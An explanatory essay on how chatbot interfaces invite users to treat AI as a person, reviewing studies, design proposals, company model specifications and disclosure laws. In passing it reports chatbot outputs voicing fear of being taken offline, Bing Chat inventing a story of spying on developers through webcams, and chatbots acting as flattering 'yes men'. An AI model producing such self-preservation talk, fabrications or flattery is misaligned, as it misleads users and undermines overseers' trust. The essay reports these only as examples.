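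| Study | What supposedly made the prediction | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| First, 200 people | Nothing; a random wheel decided | 26.0% |
| | AI, shown as a robot whose eyes followed the cursor | 41.0% |
| Second, 601 people | Nothing; a random generator decided | 15.3% |
| | AI, present only as a label | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a conversation with a chatbot | 42.0% |
| Everyday scenarios, 303 people | Nothing | 10.6% |
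| | AI | 26.7% |
| | A human expert | 36.6% |

The chatbot, instructed to make participants feel understood, held eight exchanges with each of them and ended by saying it knew what they would do next. The label alone had just as much effect. This is good evidence that a machine can acquire authority over a personal decision without a face, a voice or a conversation. But human experts had a larger effect than AI in the everyday scenarios, so the results don't support the stronger claim that a machine carries more authority than a competent person. A small check in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) had a similar result. Its 61 participants noticed whether AI advisers had a human-like or a machine-like manner, but rated both as highly competent.

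Participants were not told how accurate the AI was. On average, they guessed that it would match their choice about 62 times in 100, compared with about 50 for the random generator. Naito and Shirado point out that leaving the dollar can be rational for someone who treats their own choice as evidence of what the AI predicted. If the AI is right with probability p whichever choice people make, taking only Box B brings an average of 3p dollars, and taking both brings 1 + 3(1 − p). The first amount is larger only when p is above two-thirds. At 62 percent, a person who reasons this way should expect $1.86 from one box and $2.14 from both. The average participant's estimate was therefore slightly too low to justify giving up the dollar, and those who gave it up did not have clearly higher estimates than the rest.

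Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the result either, because people who scored higher on AI literacy were more likely to leave the dollar. In the last study, participants played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, so anyone who took only Box B got nothing. Fewer people took only Box B as the rounds went on, but 30.6 percent still did in the fifth, twice the share who did with the random generator in the earlier study.

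### A shaman behind the chatbot

If advice owes its authority to the machine, people should think less of it when they learn that no machine produced it. *AI Fortune Teller* (Kwon, Yoo and Kang, 2025) describes a South Korean art project in which seven people in their twenties and thirties consulted what they believed was a career-counselling AI. They then learned that the advice came from a *mudang*, a traditional Korean shaman, who had read each person's fortune from their name, photograph, birthdate and questions.

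The team used ChatGPT to rewrite the readings to sound like software. The shaman said one woman was "not a studying-type of person" and should start a business, but lacked the sense to succeed alone. In the chat window, this became a polite paragraph about routine tasks, "potential gaps in business acumen" and the need for reliable partners. Participants also filled in a 33-item questionnaire, but nobody used their answers, and an operator in another room sent the replies.

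After the session, the team revealed the shaman and asked whether participants now saw the advice differently. All seven kept their original view, saying that advice was only advice and the decision was theirs.

This is limited evidence against the idea that the machine supplied the authority. All seven participants were acquaintances of the team, chosen because they had no objection to consulting a shaman. A devout Christian might have reacted differently. No control group knew about the shaman from the start, and people on camera may not want to admit that a label had swayed them. An unchanged view also doesn't mean that a participant believed the advice, since some had rejected it and become more determined to do what it warned against. Kwon and colleagues made the film to provoke discussion of human agency, and it received an honorary mention at the Prix Ars Electronica, a digital art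 prize. It shows that seven willing people could find a shaman's reading useful whether it was attributed to an AI or to the shaman, but it can't show how much the AI label usually adds.

Cho and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST created ShamAIn, an AI fortune teller that explicitly claimed to be superior to humans. They presented it in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The Korea Times' *AI fortune teller and digital clergy spark debate on religion’s future* (2025) describes a one-person shrine in Seoul with candles, bells and ribbons. Visitors entered their birthdate and occupation, and the voice of a middle-aged woman announced, "I am a being that transcends human knowledge." It then told their fortunes using *saju*, a traditional Korean system based on the time of birth.

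Nam Taek-jin, who led the ShamAIn project, told The Korea Herald in *From AI Jesus to virtual shamans* that visitors began lightly but gradually shared deeper concerns and sought serious advice. The team couldn't confirm that anyone felt religious faith. Visitors might have opened up because of the claim to superhuman knowledge, but a quiet, candlelit room and a gentle voice would encourage many people to talk. ShamAIn also had a human voice and called itself "I", so it shows that designers can present a machine as both superior and human-like. It offers little evidence of whether an impersonal machine would have had the same effect.

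### Feeds that seem to carry a message

In a recommendation feed, people post the items, but software chooses and orders them, usually without giving a reason. Users make up their own explanations, which researchers call folk theories.

Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a 2015 study and found that more than half did not know an algorithm selected the posts they saw. When a friend's posts stopped appearing, some users concluded that the friend was hiding them or was not as close as they had thought. They attributed an intention to the friend that the friend did not have, and this mistake could affect the friendship. Nothing in the feed resembled a speaker, and the users made the mistake because they did not know about the algorithm.

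Other users know about the algorithm and credit it with more than it does. *In FYP We Trust* (2022), by Kelley Cotter and colleagues, describes TikTok users who take a recommended video as a message the universe has sent them through the algorithm. The creators of such videos often encourage this by telling viewers that if they are seeing the video, it is meant for them.

These viewers are partly right. The software selects videos based on what each person has watched before, so a video about heartbreak may well reach someone who has just gone through a breakup. The match is a reason to think the software has detected an interest, but no reason to believe the video's claim that an old partner is about to call. TikTok can also show the same vague video to a million people. Those it fits may remember it and leave an amazed comment, while the others scroll past, so the comments make the video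 look far more accurate than it is.

### Output as a prompt for reflection

Some people consult a source they know to be random because they want something to think about. In *Interpretive Cultures*, Prock, Epstein and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 tarot readers in North America who use AI to help interpret their cards. They explain that randomness can give a reading authority, and cite the Kantu' of Borneo, who look for omens in the behavior of birds. The omen seems impartial because nobody could have arranged what the birds did, and a shuffled deck seems impartial for the same reason.

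Several of the tarot readers similarly valued AI as a more or less "objective" outsider with no stake in the matter, and one preferred it to friends because friends would be nicer. Most interpreted the cards themselves first. One asked ChatGPT for three different readings and considered which fitted. But three participants left all the interpreting to the AI, and an experienced reader said that when her reading of the future differed from the AI's, the AI's usually came true. The sample leaves out the many tarot readers who reject AI, since most of the online communities that answered the researchers refused to advertise the study.

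*AI Séance* (Schroeder, Smith and Epstein, 2025) describes events where artists, technologists and spiritual practitioners interpreted the output of generative models in a ritual setting. The organizers report that different communities interpreted the output differently, and that more technical control could make the experience less surprising and moving. They recommend that people interpret the output themselves instead of treating a model as a machine that produces answers. These are the organizers' reflections on their own events, which they did not compare with ordinary use.

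A similar habit exists outside such groups. In *Asking about the future, opening up, and finding solace* (Lee Yoon-jung, 2026), a 35-year-old student with a job says she opens a fortune app every Sunday to see whether she has overlooked anything in her plans for the week, but that she doesn't blindly believe the fortune.

One way to separate this use from harmful credulity is to ask what the person would lose if they learned that the output was random. The student would lose nothing, because she can judge for herself whether she has forgotten an appointment. Garfinkel's physics student would have lost his reason for leaving university. The woman with the bad back needs a true answer, and reflecting on a random one would not tell her whether ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. A person can also move from one use to the other, as ShamAIn's visitors may have done when they stopped playing and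 began to ask for serious advice.

A chatbot is a less neutral prompt than a deck of cards because it adapts to the wording of the question and sometimes to stored memories of earlier conversations. One of the tarot readers suspected that the AI "is designed to tell me exactly what I want to hear". Another called ChatGPT "a little bit of a yes man", so they specifically asked it to look for blind spots.

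## The arguments over whether an interface should present a person

The tarot reader corrected ChatGPT's manner by telling it to look for blind spots. Designers could make that kind of correction for all users, but they disagree about how far to go. Some would edit only a chatbot's wording, while others would replace the chat window altogether. A third group wants to make the machinery behind the screen visible, and a fourth wants to keep human-like features wherever they help.

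The dispute is much older than language models. In 1997 Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

### Sliders or agents

Shneiderman wanted software to show people the objects they are working with and let them act on those objects directly, an approach he had named direct manipulation in 1982. Users point at objects instead of typing commands, they can undo every action, and the display responds within a tenth of a second. One of his examples, FilmFinder, showed each film as a dot, placed by its year and popularity. Moving a slider for length removed the films that were too long, and when fewer than 25 remained, their titles appeared.

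His best argument was that people notice things in a display that nobody programmed a computer to look for. A similar display plotted 4,700 young offenders by their age and by how long officials took to decide on their treatment. His team suspected a bug when odd lines appeared. They clicked on the lines and found young people from one county who had all been brought in on the same day, on the same drug charge, after police raids.

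Maes wanted software agents, programs that learn a person's preferences, take the initiative and keep working while the person does something else. Her laboratory had built agents that bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell one to sell a CD within two months, asking $12 and accepting no less than $9. She argued that the web was too large and disorderly to lay out on a screen, that many of its users had no training, and that people with too much to do have to delegate. She said she wouldn't want to repair her car's engine even if the car had a perfect interface for doing it.

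Maes said that most agents have no human-like form, and she agreed with Shneiderman that the most successful ones were nearly invisible, so this was not a debate between a tool and an artificial person. Whether software acts on its own is a separate choice from whether it presents itself as a person. A program with no name or face could reorder the woman's blood pressure tablets every month, while Clara, with her photograph, might only answer questions.

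Shneiderman objected that human-like interfaces deceive users, make software harder to predict and weaken people's sense of responsibility for the result. He pointed to commercial failures such as Microsoft's Bob and concluded that the social interface was not the future of computing. That prediction was wrong, since chatbots are now the most familiar form of AI. But their popularity doesn't refute his point about responsibility. During one of the debates, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a sort of agent. Almost all the pictures a colleague was taking with it at the time came out blurred, because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on a small area in the center. Shneiderman thought that he, the colleague and the manufacturer might each be partly to blame.

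Maes answered worries about mistakes by proposing to use agents where mistakes do little harm. If an agent suggests a dull web page, the user loses a few seconds. A mistake about ibuprofen and blood pressure could harm the user's health, so her case for delegation doesn't automatically extend to that kind of advice, although current systems are far more reliable than hers were.

By the end of the debate, the two had moved closer together. Both could accept adaptive software that works underneath an interface the user controls, and Maes imagined a version of FilmFinder in which an agent highlighted films the user might like. Eric Horvitz responded with principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation, and illustrated them with Lookout, a system for scheduling meetings.

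### Keeping the chat but changing the wording

The least disruptive proposal is to keep the chat window and edit the text that appears in it. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) catalogued 28 kinds of edit that might make a chatbot's output less human-like. They found nine in earlier research, then paid 350 Americans to read real chatbot replies, mark whatever seemed human-like and rewrite it. Participants used all nine and were the only source for 13 others.

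Editing out human-like wording is easy to justify when the wording is false. In a talk on the work of Cheng and colleagues, two of the researchers give examples such as "I have a child" and "I don't know if they will take me offline. I fear they will." Outside fiction, users lose nothing when a developer removes such sentences, and they may avoid a mistaken belief about the system's life. Developers can also change wording without redesigning the product.

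Wording that also carries information is harder to edit. Suppose Clara gives the woman with the bad back a longer reply than before. The table shows each line with edits from the catalogue applied.

| Clara's line | After editing | Kind of edit | What the woman loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hi, I'm Clara! I'm so sorry about your back." | Deleted | Remove greetings, self-reference and empathy | Some warmth |
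| "I understand that you take tablets for high blood pressure." | "The question mentions tablets for high blood pressure." | Remove verbs of thinking | Nothing |
| "I think ibuprofen could be a problem with them, but I'm not sure which ones you take." | "Ibuprofen is a problem with these tablets." | Remove "I" and expressions of uncertainty | The information that the answer depends on the tablet |
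| "If you also take a water pill, the combination can harm your kidneys." | Deleted | Remove information the user did not ask for | A risk she may not know about |
| "You should ask a pharmacist before you take any." | "Some sources recommend asking a pharmacist." | Remove direct advice and mention sources | A clear instruction |
| "How long has your back been hurting?" | Deleted | Remove expressions of interest in the user | A question that might change the advice |

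The edited reply is shorter and sounds more certain, but it is worse advice. A sensible editor would not apply every edit in the catalogue at once, and some of the losses are avoidable. For example, "Whether ibuprofen is safe depends on the tablet" keeps the doubt without using "I". The participants also edited selectively, tending to remove uncertainty when a factual answer seemed evasive and to add it when the subject was a matter of opinion. Cheng and colleagues warn that either edit could increase overreliance instead of reducing it, depending on the wording.

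Other edits produced awkward text. One reply described the system as having been "a young teenager" from 2008 to 2012, and a participant changed this to "a young AI", which still implied a childhood. Another participant replaced "I am not allowed" with "One is not allowed" in a sentence about classified information, but left in "my coworkers". Some participants deliberately made the text more mechanical, changing "I'm ready!" to "Prepared for input." The new wording sounds less like a person but much like a robot in a film, so the edit may only have replaced one character with another.

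Participants also counted a wide range of text as human-like. About 80 percent of the examples contained something that at least one participant found human-like. Some objected to long answers because thoroughness suggested a process of thought, and some even objected to "Confidence: 100%". Others thought spelling and factual mistakes were human and corrected them, which suggests that they expected a machine to be accurate. If readers share that expectation, polished impersonal text could encourage the machine heuristic, and readers might be less likely to doubt any remaining errors.

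Participants also saw responding to the user at all as human-like, though they accepted that the output would be useless if it didn't respond. No edit to the replies can remove that impression as long as the interface is a chat. The study did not measure how other readers responded to the rewritten replies. Only five of the 11 earlier papers that proposed edits had tested whether the edits reduced anthropomorphism.

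### Disclaimers

The best-known addition is a statement that the system is an AI. This disclaimer is true and easy to add, and it may stop someone from mistaking a chatbot for a person. It also leaves the useful parts of a reply intact, while most deletions in the table remove some of them.

But different disclaimers address different beliefs. "This is an AI" gives a user a reason to doubt that there is a mind behind the words feeling sorry about her back, while "AI can make mistakes" gives her a reason to doubt their authority. Neither identifies which sentence is mistaken, and the first could even give the words more authority if she believes that machines are more objective than pharmacists. Reeves and Nass argue that people respond socially even to machines they know are machines, so reminding her may change little.

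A disclaimer can also be too small to matter. In January 2026, So and colleagues noticed, the opening screen of Anthropic's chatbot Claude carried a notice in its smallest type that Claude was an AI and could make mistakes. ChatGPT's opening screen showed the greeting "Where should we begin?"

### Replacing the chat window

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues, 2026) argues that the conversational format itself is the problem. A search engine shows several sources side by side, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, so users can't see which views it left out. Turn-taking also encourages the habits of ordinary conversation, in which people cooperate and seldom demand evidence. A chatbot often ends its reply by suggesting next steps, which encourages the user to move on instead of checking the reply.

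Older tools show more of their working. Someone who doubts a total in a spreadsheet can click on the cell and read the formula, and someone using a search engine has to compare the results. A chatbot combines these steps into one piece of prose. Ghosh and colleagues believe that people who rely on such prose will gradually lose the skill and motivation to do the steps themselves.

They would make conversation optional and build most AI systems around a specific task, using tools such as sliders, simulations, structured queries and rule editors. The woman with the bad back might choose ibuprofen from a list, then set the dose with one slider and the number of days with another. If the warning grew more serious as she added days, she would learn that duration matters, which she might never have thought to ask about.

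On a canvas, the system produces a draft and the user selects and edits parts of it. Ghosh and colleagues mention Claude Design, an Anthropic product that works this way. They also mention Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user uploads and cites the passages it used. The woman could upload the leaflet that came with her tablets and check each claim against it.

Inline suggestions, such as the grey text in a notes app, don't present a conversational partner. A user can accept one with a keystroke or keep typing. But the suggested text continues the user's own sentence, so they may later forget that they didn't write it and would then have no source to trust or distrust.

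A designer can also show several outputs for the same prompt side by side. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists such an interface among designs that make people slow down and compare. The list also includes two tools for people learning to program. One scrambles blocks of AI-written code, which the learner must put in order before using the code. The other inserts errors into the code for the learner to find and fix. Both make users examine the output, but few people asking about a sore back would want to do that extra work.

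Side-by-side outputs help only if they differ when the truth is in doubt. Ghosh and colleagues themselves cite a study by Jiang and colleagues in which models from different companies, asked for a metaphor for time, all gave one of two answers. If several models have learned the same mistake, displaying their answers together would make the mistake look like a consensus.

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) also criticizes the single voice, but recommends interfaces in which several AI personas discuss a question. Clara might recommend ibuprofen, and a second persona might object that Clara had not asked about kidney disease. The user would see a disagreement that a single reply would have hidden. But the user would also have two imaginary people to deal with instead of one, and could easily mistake a staged argument for independent advice if the same model wrote both parts.

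The main objection to abandoning chat is that a slider works only if the designer anticipated what the user would need to adjust. A woman who knows her medicine as "the small white ones" can't pick it from a list, but she can describe it to a chatbot, which can ask what is printed on the box. Maes had made a similar point about untrained users. Ghosh and colleagues say they oppose only the dominance of chat, and they accept that conversation helps some disabled people, language learners and people who find ordinary software difficult.

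Several of the harms they blame on chatbots also don't depend on conversation. They discuss fake sexual images, for example, but some of the websites that make them only ask the user to upload a photograph. They also discuss the electricity and water that data centers use, but a slider connected to the same model would need the same data center. They concede that new interfaces built on the same infrastructure would reproduce such harms.

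The pharmacy's risk score is a useful test of their proposal because it already has one task and no conversation. This design would remove most reasons to imagine a partner, but users could still give the score more authority than it deserves. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also want such tools to show their data, their uncertainty and the alternatives considered. They did not test any of these designs on users and call for others to do so.

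### Making the machinery visible

A designer could also keep the conversation and change what the interface compares the system to. So and colleagues point out that the comparison with a person comes from the layout as well as the language. Chat windows borrow speech bubbles, blinking dots and typing effects from messaging apps, and animations make computation look like reflection. So and colleagues also describe the pauses before an answer as artificial, but that no longer fits every pause, since many current models spend longer computing before they answer a hard question. The dots shown during those pauses may still be theatrical.

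So and colleagues want a metaphor to draw attention to how a language model differs from a person, including its dependence on data, human labor and energy. They place their suggestions along a spectrum.

At one end of the range of designs, called anti-anthropomorphism, the interface exposes the machinery. It might appear as a fire or a generator and display how much energy each answer used, or as a data center that is analyzing the user. TalkTuner, an existing dashboard, applies the second idea by showing what a chatbot has inferred about the person typing. An older user might discover that the system had taken her for a 25-year-old. She couldn't have learned this from the reply, and it would give her a good reason to doubt the chatbot's advice.

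At the other end, hyper-anthropomorphism exaggerates human features until they become uncomfortable. Eyecam is a webcam shaped like a human eye, with silicone flesh, that moves and blinks like a real one. It makes people feel that the camera is watching them, which is easy to forget with an ordinary webcam. So and colleagues also imagine a chatbot presented as a company employee who claps loudly after everything the user types. The applause would make the flattery in ordinary chatbot replies look hollow. So and colleagues take the principle from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, who wanted audiences to stay aware that they were watching a play.

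Physical objects can also change what people compare an AI to. Be the Beat puts an AI music generator in a boombox, which picks music to suit a person's dancing. Stochastic Parrot is a feathered device that sits on the user's shoulder and talks. Its makers intended the parrot to suggest imitation without understanding, but whether that describes language models is contested. The parrot could also mislead people in the opposite direction from Clara's photograph, by making them trust accurate advice too little. A current model's answer about ibuprofen is usually much better than the comparison with a parrot would lead them to expect.

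The strongest reason to take the spectrum seriously is that it treats human-likeness as something a designer can increase or reduce. Some complain that strange interfaces are inconvenient, but So and colleagues reply that friction may be what someone needs when a conversation is leading them toward harm, and that it could even save a life.

Their paper, however, is a proposal that leaves user tests to future work, so it doesn't show whether a clapping employee would make people think critically or just laugh. A fire on the screen might teach the woman something true about electricity, but it would not help her decide whether ibuprofen is safe. Dashboards such as TalkTuner look more promising here because they show information that bears on the answer. An uncanny face also carries the risk that some users will respond to it as a person, even though it is exaggerated.

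### Keeping human-likeness where it helps

Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanizing Machines* that researchers have focused too much on the dangers of human-like design and given designers little practical guidance. They treat human-likeness as something designers can increase or decrease to suit each purpose. They distinguish four kinds of human-like cue and suggest where to use each.

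| Kind of cue | Examples | Where to use it | Where to keep it low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | Face, avatar, name | Children's learning | Government services |
| Linguistic | "I", polite phrases, emotional words | Education | Finance |
| Behavioral | Taking turns, adapting to the user, acting unprompted | Social companions | Legal chatbots |
| Cognitive | Visible reasoning, doubt, empathy | Mental health | Search engines |

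On this view, many chatbots anger or disappoint people by looking more capable than they are, and the remedy is to match a system's appearance to its abilities, its purpose and the user's culture. Xiao and colleagues give the example of "maybe", which Americans tend to hear as polite and Koreans as evasive. They would also let users adjust the human-like features, so the woman could turn off Clara's photograph but keep the follow-up questions.

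The best example from supporters of human-like interfaces is a medical system that gives its reasons in terms doctors already use, such as the patient's benefit and the patient's right to choose. A doctor can then see where the system's reasoning goes wrong, which a bare score would not allow. But a printed guideline can also give reasons in those terms, and nobody mistakes a guideline for a person, so the example is a better argument for explanations than for human-likeness.

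Matching cues to ability also leaves a problem, because a face or a kind word suggests care as well as competence. Clara could give better advice about drug interactions than any pharmacist and still feel nothing about the woman's back. As the advice improved, the rule would permit a warmer and more lifelike Clara. The user would then have more reason to trust the advice, but no more reason to think that Clara cared about her.

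The recommendations also conflict with some of the warnings in the same paper. Xiao and colleagues recommend a friendly avatar for children in their table, but in their discussion of ethics they list children among the people whom realistic cues might deceive or exploit. They also suggest that human-likeness might start high to engage new users and adapt later, but a company that earns more when people stay longer would have little reason to reduce it.

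They cite studies in which "I" and emotional language made output seem more credible, but that is a benefit only if the output deserves to be trusted. They did no user studies and acknowledge that companies could use their framework to build more manipulative products. Their argument is most persuasive when the human-like feature has a practical use. A follow-up question about kidney disease can improve the advice, but it is hard to see how a photograph would.

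### What AI developers tell their models to do

The largest AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's formal framework for model behavior, and as partly a target rather than a claim that models already behave this way.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaves the question of AI consciousness consciously unanswered*, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to be warm and polite but not to seem to have an existence of its own. The company leaves out an invented life story, romantic feelings and a drive for self-preservation. It keeps words such as "think" and "remember" because non-experts understand them easily, but intends them only as metaphors. When users ask about consciousness, OpenAI wants its models to explain that the question is complicated, though at the time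 of the article they often just answered "no".

In the essay *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI notes that people name their cars and feel bad for a robot vacuum stuck under the furniture, and recalls waving goodbye to a driverless taxi with her mother. If people treat a taxi this way, no choice of wording will stop them from treating a chatbot the same way. But wording may still matter, because a chatbot, unlike a taxi, can generate messages claiming to remember the user.

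Users can't tell which words a company means as metaphors, and some of these words have also become more literal. For example, "remember" is a fairly good description of what a chatbot does when it stores facts from earlier conversations and retrieves them later. A user who expects it to recall which tablets she takes may be right.

Making output less human-like can also conflict with a developer's other aims. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as a way to limit the damage from a model's mistakes. But participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues often deleted expressions of uncertainty because these sounded human. To meet both aims, a developer would have to phrase doubt impersonally, as in the ibuprofen example, where the answer depends on the tablet.

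Anthropic's equivalent document, Claude's constitution, is more open about what the model might be. The version published in January 2026 bars Claude from ever denying that it is an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. It also discusses whether Claude might have some kind of consciousness. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Chief Calls Claude Consciousness Speculation ‘Dangerous’* (2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, criticized Anthropic for including such speculation in a document that shapes how the chatbot describes itself.

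Both sides have a reasonable argument. A model trained on a document that takes its possible consciousness seriously may produce text that leads users to believe it is conscious. But a flat denial would also tell users something nobody has established, so honest output has to leave the question open.

In September 2026 Microsoft AI published its own 37-page draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, and asked the public to comment. Suleyman called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft means the draft to guide development from 2027, so it is not a description of how Microsoft's products present themselves today.

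The most prominent rules in Microsoft's draft concern control. Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning. These rules address Shneiderman's concern with responsibility more than his dislike of human-like characters, since a model could obey both rules whether or not its interface presented a person. Visible reasoning may even make a system seem more human. Xiao and colleagues count it among the cognitive cues, and participants in the study by Cheng and colleagues took signs of reasoning as evidence of thought.

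### What the law requires

A company can rewrite its own document at any time, but some rules on how an AI presents itself are legally binding. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

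New York and California have rules for companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to remind users at least every three hours during a long conversation that they are not communicating with a human. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires a clear notice wherever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the operator knows to be minors.

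All three laws rely on disclosure, and none forbids a name, a face, a voice or the word "I". The pharmacy could keep Clara's photograph and sympathetic wording if it identified Clara as an AI assistant. A search snippet or a line of autocomplete would need no such notice, because nobody is likely to mistake it for a person. These disclosure duties also do not require the pharmacy to explain why its score is a 7.

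## Which design choices change what users attribute

Rules about names, photographs and wording can protect users only if those features change what users believe. If human-like cues trigger social responses, removing them should reduce what users attribute to the machine. If users supply most of the meaning themselves, or if fluent language is enough to suggest a mind, a plainer interface should change little. The 1994 politeness experiment can't settle which view is right, because participants responded socially to its faceless tutor, but that response did not appear in the replication.

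In newer experiments, researchers randomly assign people to more and less human-like versions of the same chatbot. This lets them measure the effect of a name or a friendly tone, but not the effect of conversation itself, because every version involves a conversation.

### Human-like wording

DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies*, set out to list the ways in which text can seem human. They collected 50 sources, mostly news articles and social media posts, in which someone had described a system's text as human-like or harmful. They took 395 outputs from these and marked everything that a reader might see as human-like. The result was a list of 19 types of expression, including these seven:

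| Type of expression | Example | When it would be true |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | "I will remember this conversation" | If the system stores the conversation and can retrieve it |
| Self-assessment | "My previous response was an error on my part" | If the earlier answer was wrong |
| Conventionality | "that's against my rules" | If the developer set such a rule |
| Relationships | "You are one of my favorite users" | If the system preferred some users to others |
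| Embodiment | "I sit quietly for a while every day" | If the system had a body |
| Vulnerability | "Please don't hate me." | It makes no claim, but implies that hatred would hurt |
| Language manipulation | "Whatcha up to?" | It makes no claim, but sounds like a friend |

Human-like wording can be accurate and useful. In one case, testers hid a sentence about pizza toppings among unrelated documents and asked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus a question about it. The reply included the correct suspicion that someone had inserted the sentence as a joke or a test. DeVrio and colleagues class this as an expression of intelligence.

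Some false claims by chatbots are more likely to mislead users than others. When a Kindroid chatbot suggested "let's grab brunch", the user pointed out that it was an AI. Microsoft's Bing Chat told a story about watching developers through their webcams, which was almost certainly invented too. DeVrio and colleagues suggest that people may find such claims easier to believe because software can use a webcam. If a company removed only the references to meals and children, the more convincing inventions would remain.

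No editor could remove every human-like expression, and DeVrio and colleagues conclude that all language is fundamentally human. They list "I'm just a language model!" as a human-like expression because, although it denies being human, it suggests that the system can assess what it is. They also count commands, such as advice to rest after a head injury, as a sign of assertiveness. By that standard, the ibuprofen advice contains a human-like expression on all five screens, because "Ask a pharmacist or doctor" is a command.

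But a phrase that some reader might find human-like may have no effect on most readers. The researchers deliberately marked expressions generously and did not test how users responded. *Comparing Automatic Metrics with Human Perceptions*, a pilot study of three chatbots, found that automated scores for human-like text did not match users' impressions well. Counting the expressions in a reply is therefore a poor substitute for asking users.

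### A photograph, a name and a writing style

Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested three chatbot features separately. Participants asked a chatbot how to invest their savings, and 1,256 passed the attention checks. The chatbot had either a photograph of a person or a picture of a computer, was called either "David" or a code such as "bot#156", and wrote either in a friendly style with small talk or in a distant, procedural one. Each participant saw one of the eight possible combinations, then rated the chatbot on four items from the Godspeed anthropomorphism questionnaire, using a seven-point scale.

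| Feature | Average rating, human-like version | Average rating, machine-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

The overall result was F(7, 1248) = 2.89. F compares the variation between the eight designs' average ratings with the variation among people who saw the same design. If the design made no difference, F would be close to 1, and a value of 2.89 or higher would occur only about 5 times in 1,000. The design therefore almost certainly had some effect, but with so many participants even a small effect can produce this result.

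Eta squared measures the size of the effect as the share of the variation in ratings that the design accounts for. The same numbers give (7 × 2.89) / (7 × 2.89 + 1248) = 0.016, or 1.6 percent. The other 98.4 percent is variation among people who saw the same design. Even between the two extreme designs, David with his photograph and small talk and the coded bot with neither, average ratings differed by only 0.57 points. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who had met David would give the higher rating only about 60 percent of the time.

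User characteristics were more closely related to the ratings than the design was. People who said they knew more about finance rated the chatbot as more human-like, and the correlation of 0.26 corresponds to about 7 percent of the variation in ratings, four times as much as the design. Some people may choose high numbers on every scale, which would inflate the correlation. Still, the design's small effect fits better with the view that much of the attribution comes from the user.

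Writing style may have mattered most because it is present in every message, while a user can stop noticing a picture or a name after the first one. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the style condition changed the tone, the small talk and the pauses with "thinking" dots together, whereas the name condition changed only a label. Adding a photograph and a human name to a chatbot that wrote like a machine did not raise its score. It scored 0.08 points below the fully machine-like design, a difference that could easily be chance. Replacing Clara's name with a code would therefore probably change very little, and rewriting the replies might change slightly more.

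The eight designs made no significant difference to trust in the chatbot's competence or goodwill. People who rated the chatbot as more human-like trusted it more, but that is a correlation between two ratings by the same person.

The average rating also doesn't show which kind of human-likeness a feature changed. In *The Right Kind of Human-Like*, Ischen, Wang and Smit (2026) used responses from 373 people to separate human-likeness into appearance, capacity and personality, and to divide capacity into feeling, communicating, choosing and thinking. A name might make a chatbot seem more human in appearance without making anyone believe it can feel.

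### What people notice in a conversation

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with 3,500 people in ten countries for *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. Participants chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for four or five minutes, in their own language, about everyday subjects such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and its instructions barred it from claiming to have a body or emotions.

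In the first study, 68 percent of the 1,100 participants rated the chatbot as somewhat or completely human-like, and 25 percent rated it as machine-like. The researchers also asked participants to describe in their own words what made it feel, or not feel, like talking to a human.

| What people mentioned | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| How the conversation flowed | 32.1% |
| Whether it understood their perspective | 24.4% |
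| How fast it responded | 22.5% |
| Whether it seemed authentic | 18.4% |
| Intelligence | 8.8% |
| Empathy | 5.5% |
| Consciousness, morality, a soul or warmth | Under 0.5% for each |

These figures combine praise and complaints. The figure for response speed, for example, includes both people who thought the chatbot answered too quickly to be human and people who found its pace natural. The table therefore shows which features people paid attention to, but not whether each one made the chatbot seem more or less human.

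On the rating scales, 75 percent of the same participants described the chatbot as conscious, yet almost nobody mentioned consciousness without being asked. It seems more likely that they hadn't considered the question until they saw the scale than that they had an opinion but thought other things were more relevant. Some may also have taken "conscious" to mean attentive.

Ratings of the chatbot's human-likeness differed widely by country. On a five-point scale, they averaged 3.98 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, but 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. People in some countries tend to give higher ratings whatever the subject, so beliefs about the chatbot may not explain the whole gap.

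In the second study, the researchers changed the chatbot itself for 2,400 people in six of the countries. One set of changes gave it a human emoji, a name such as Alex, informal language, replies of varying length and a less regular response speed. The other made it warm and empathetic, with follow-up questions and a style that adapted to the user. Participants saw a chatbot with one set, both or neither.

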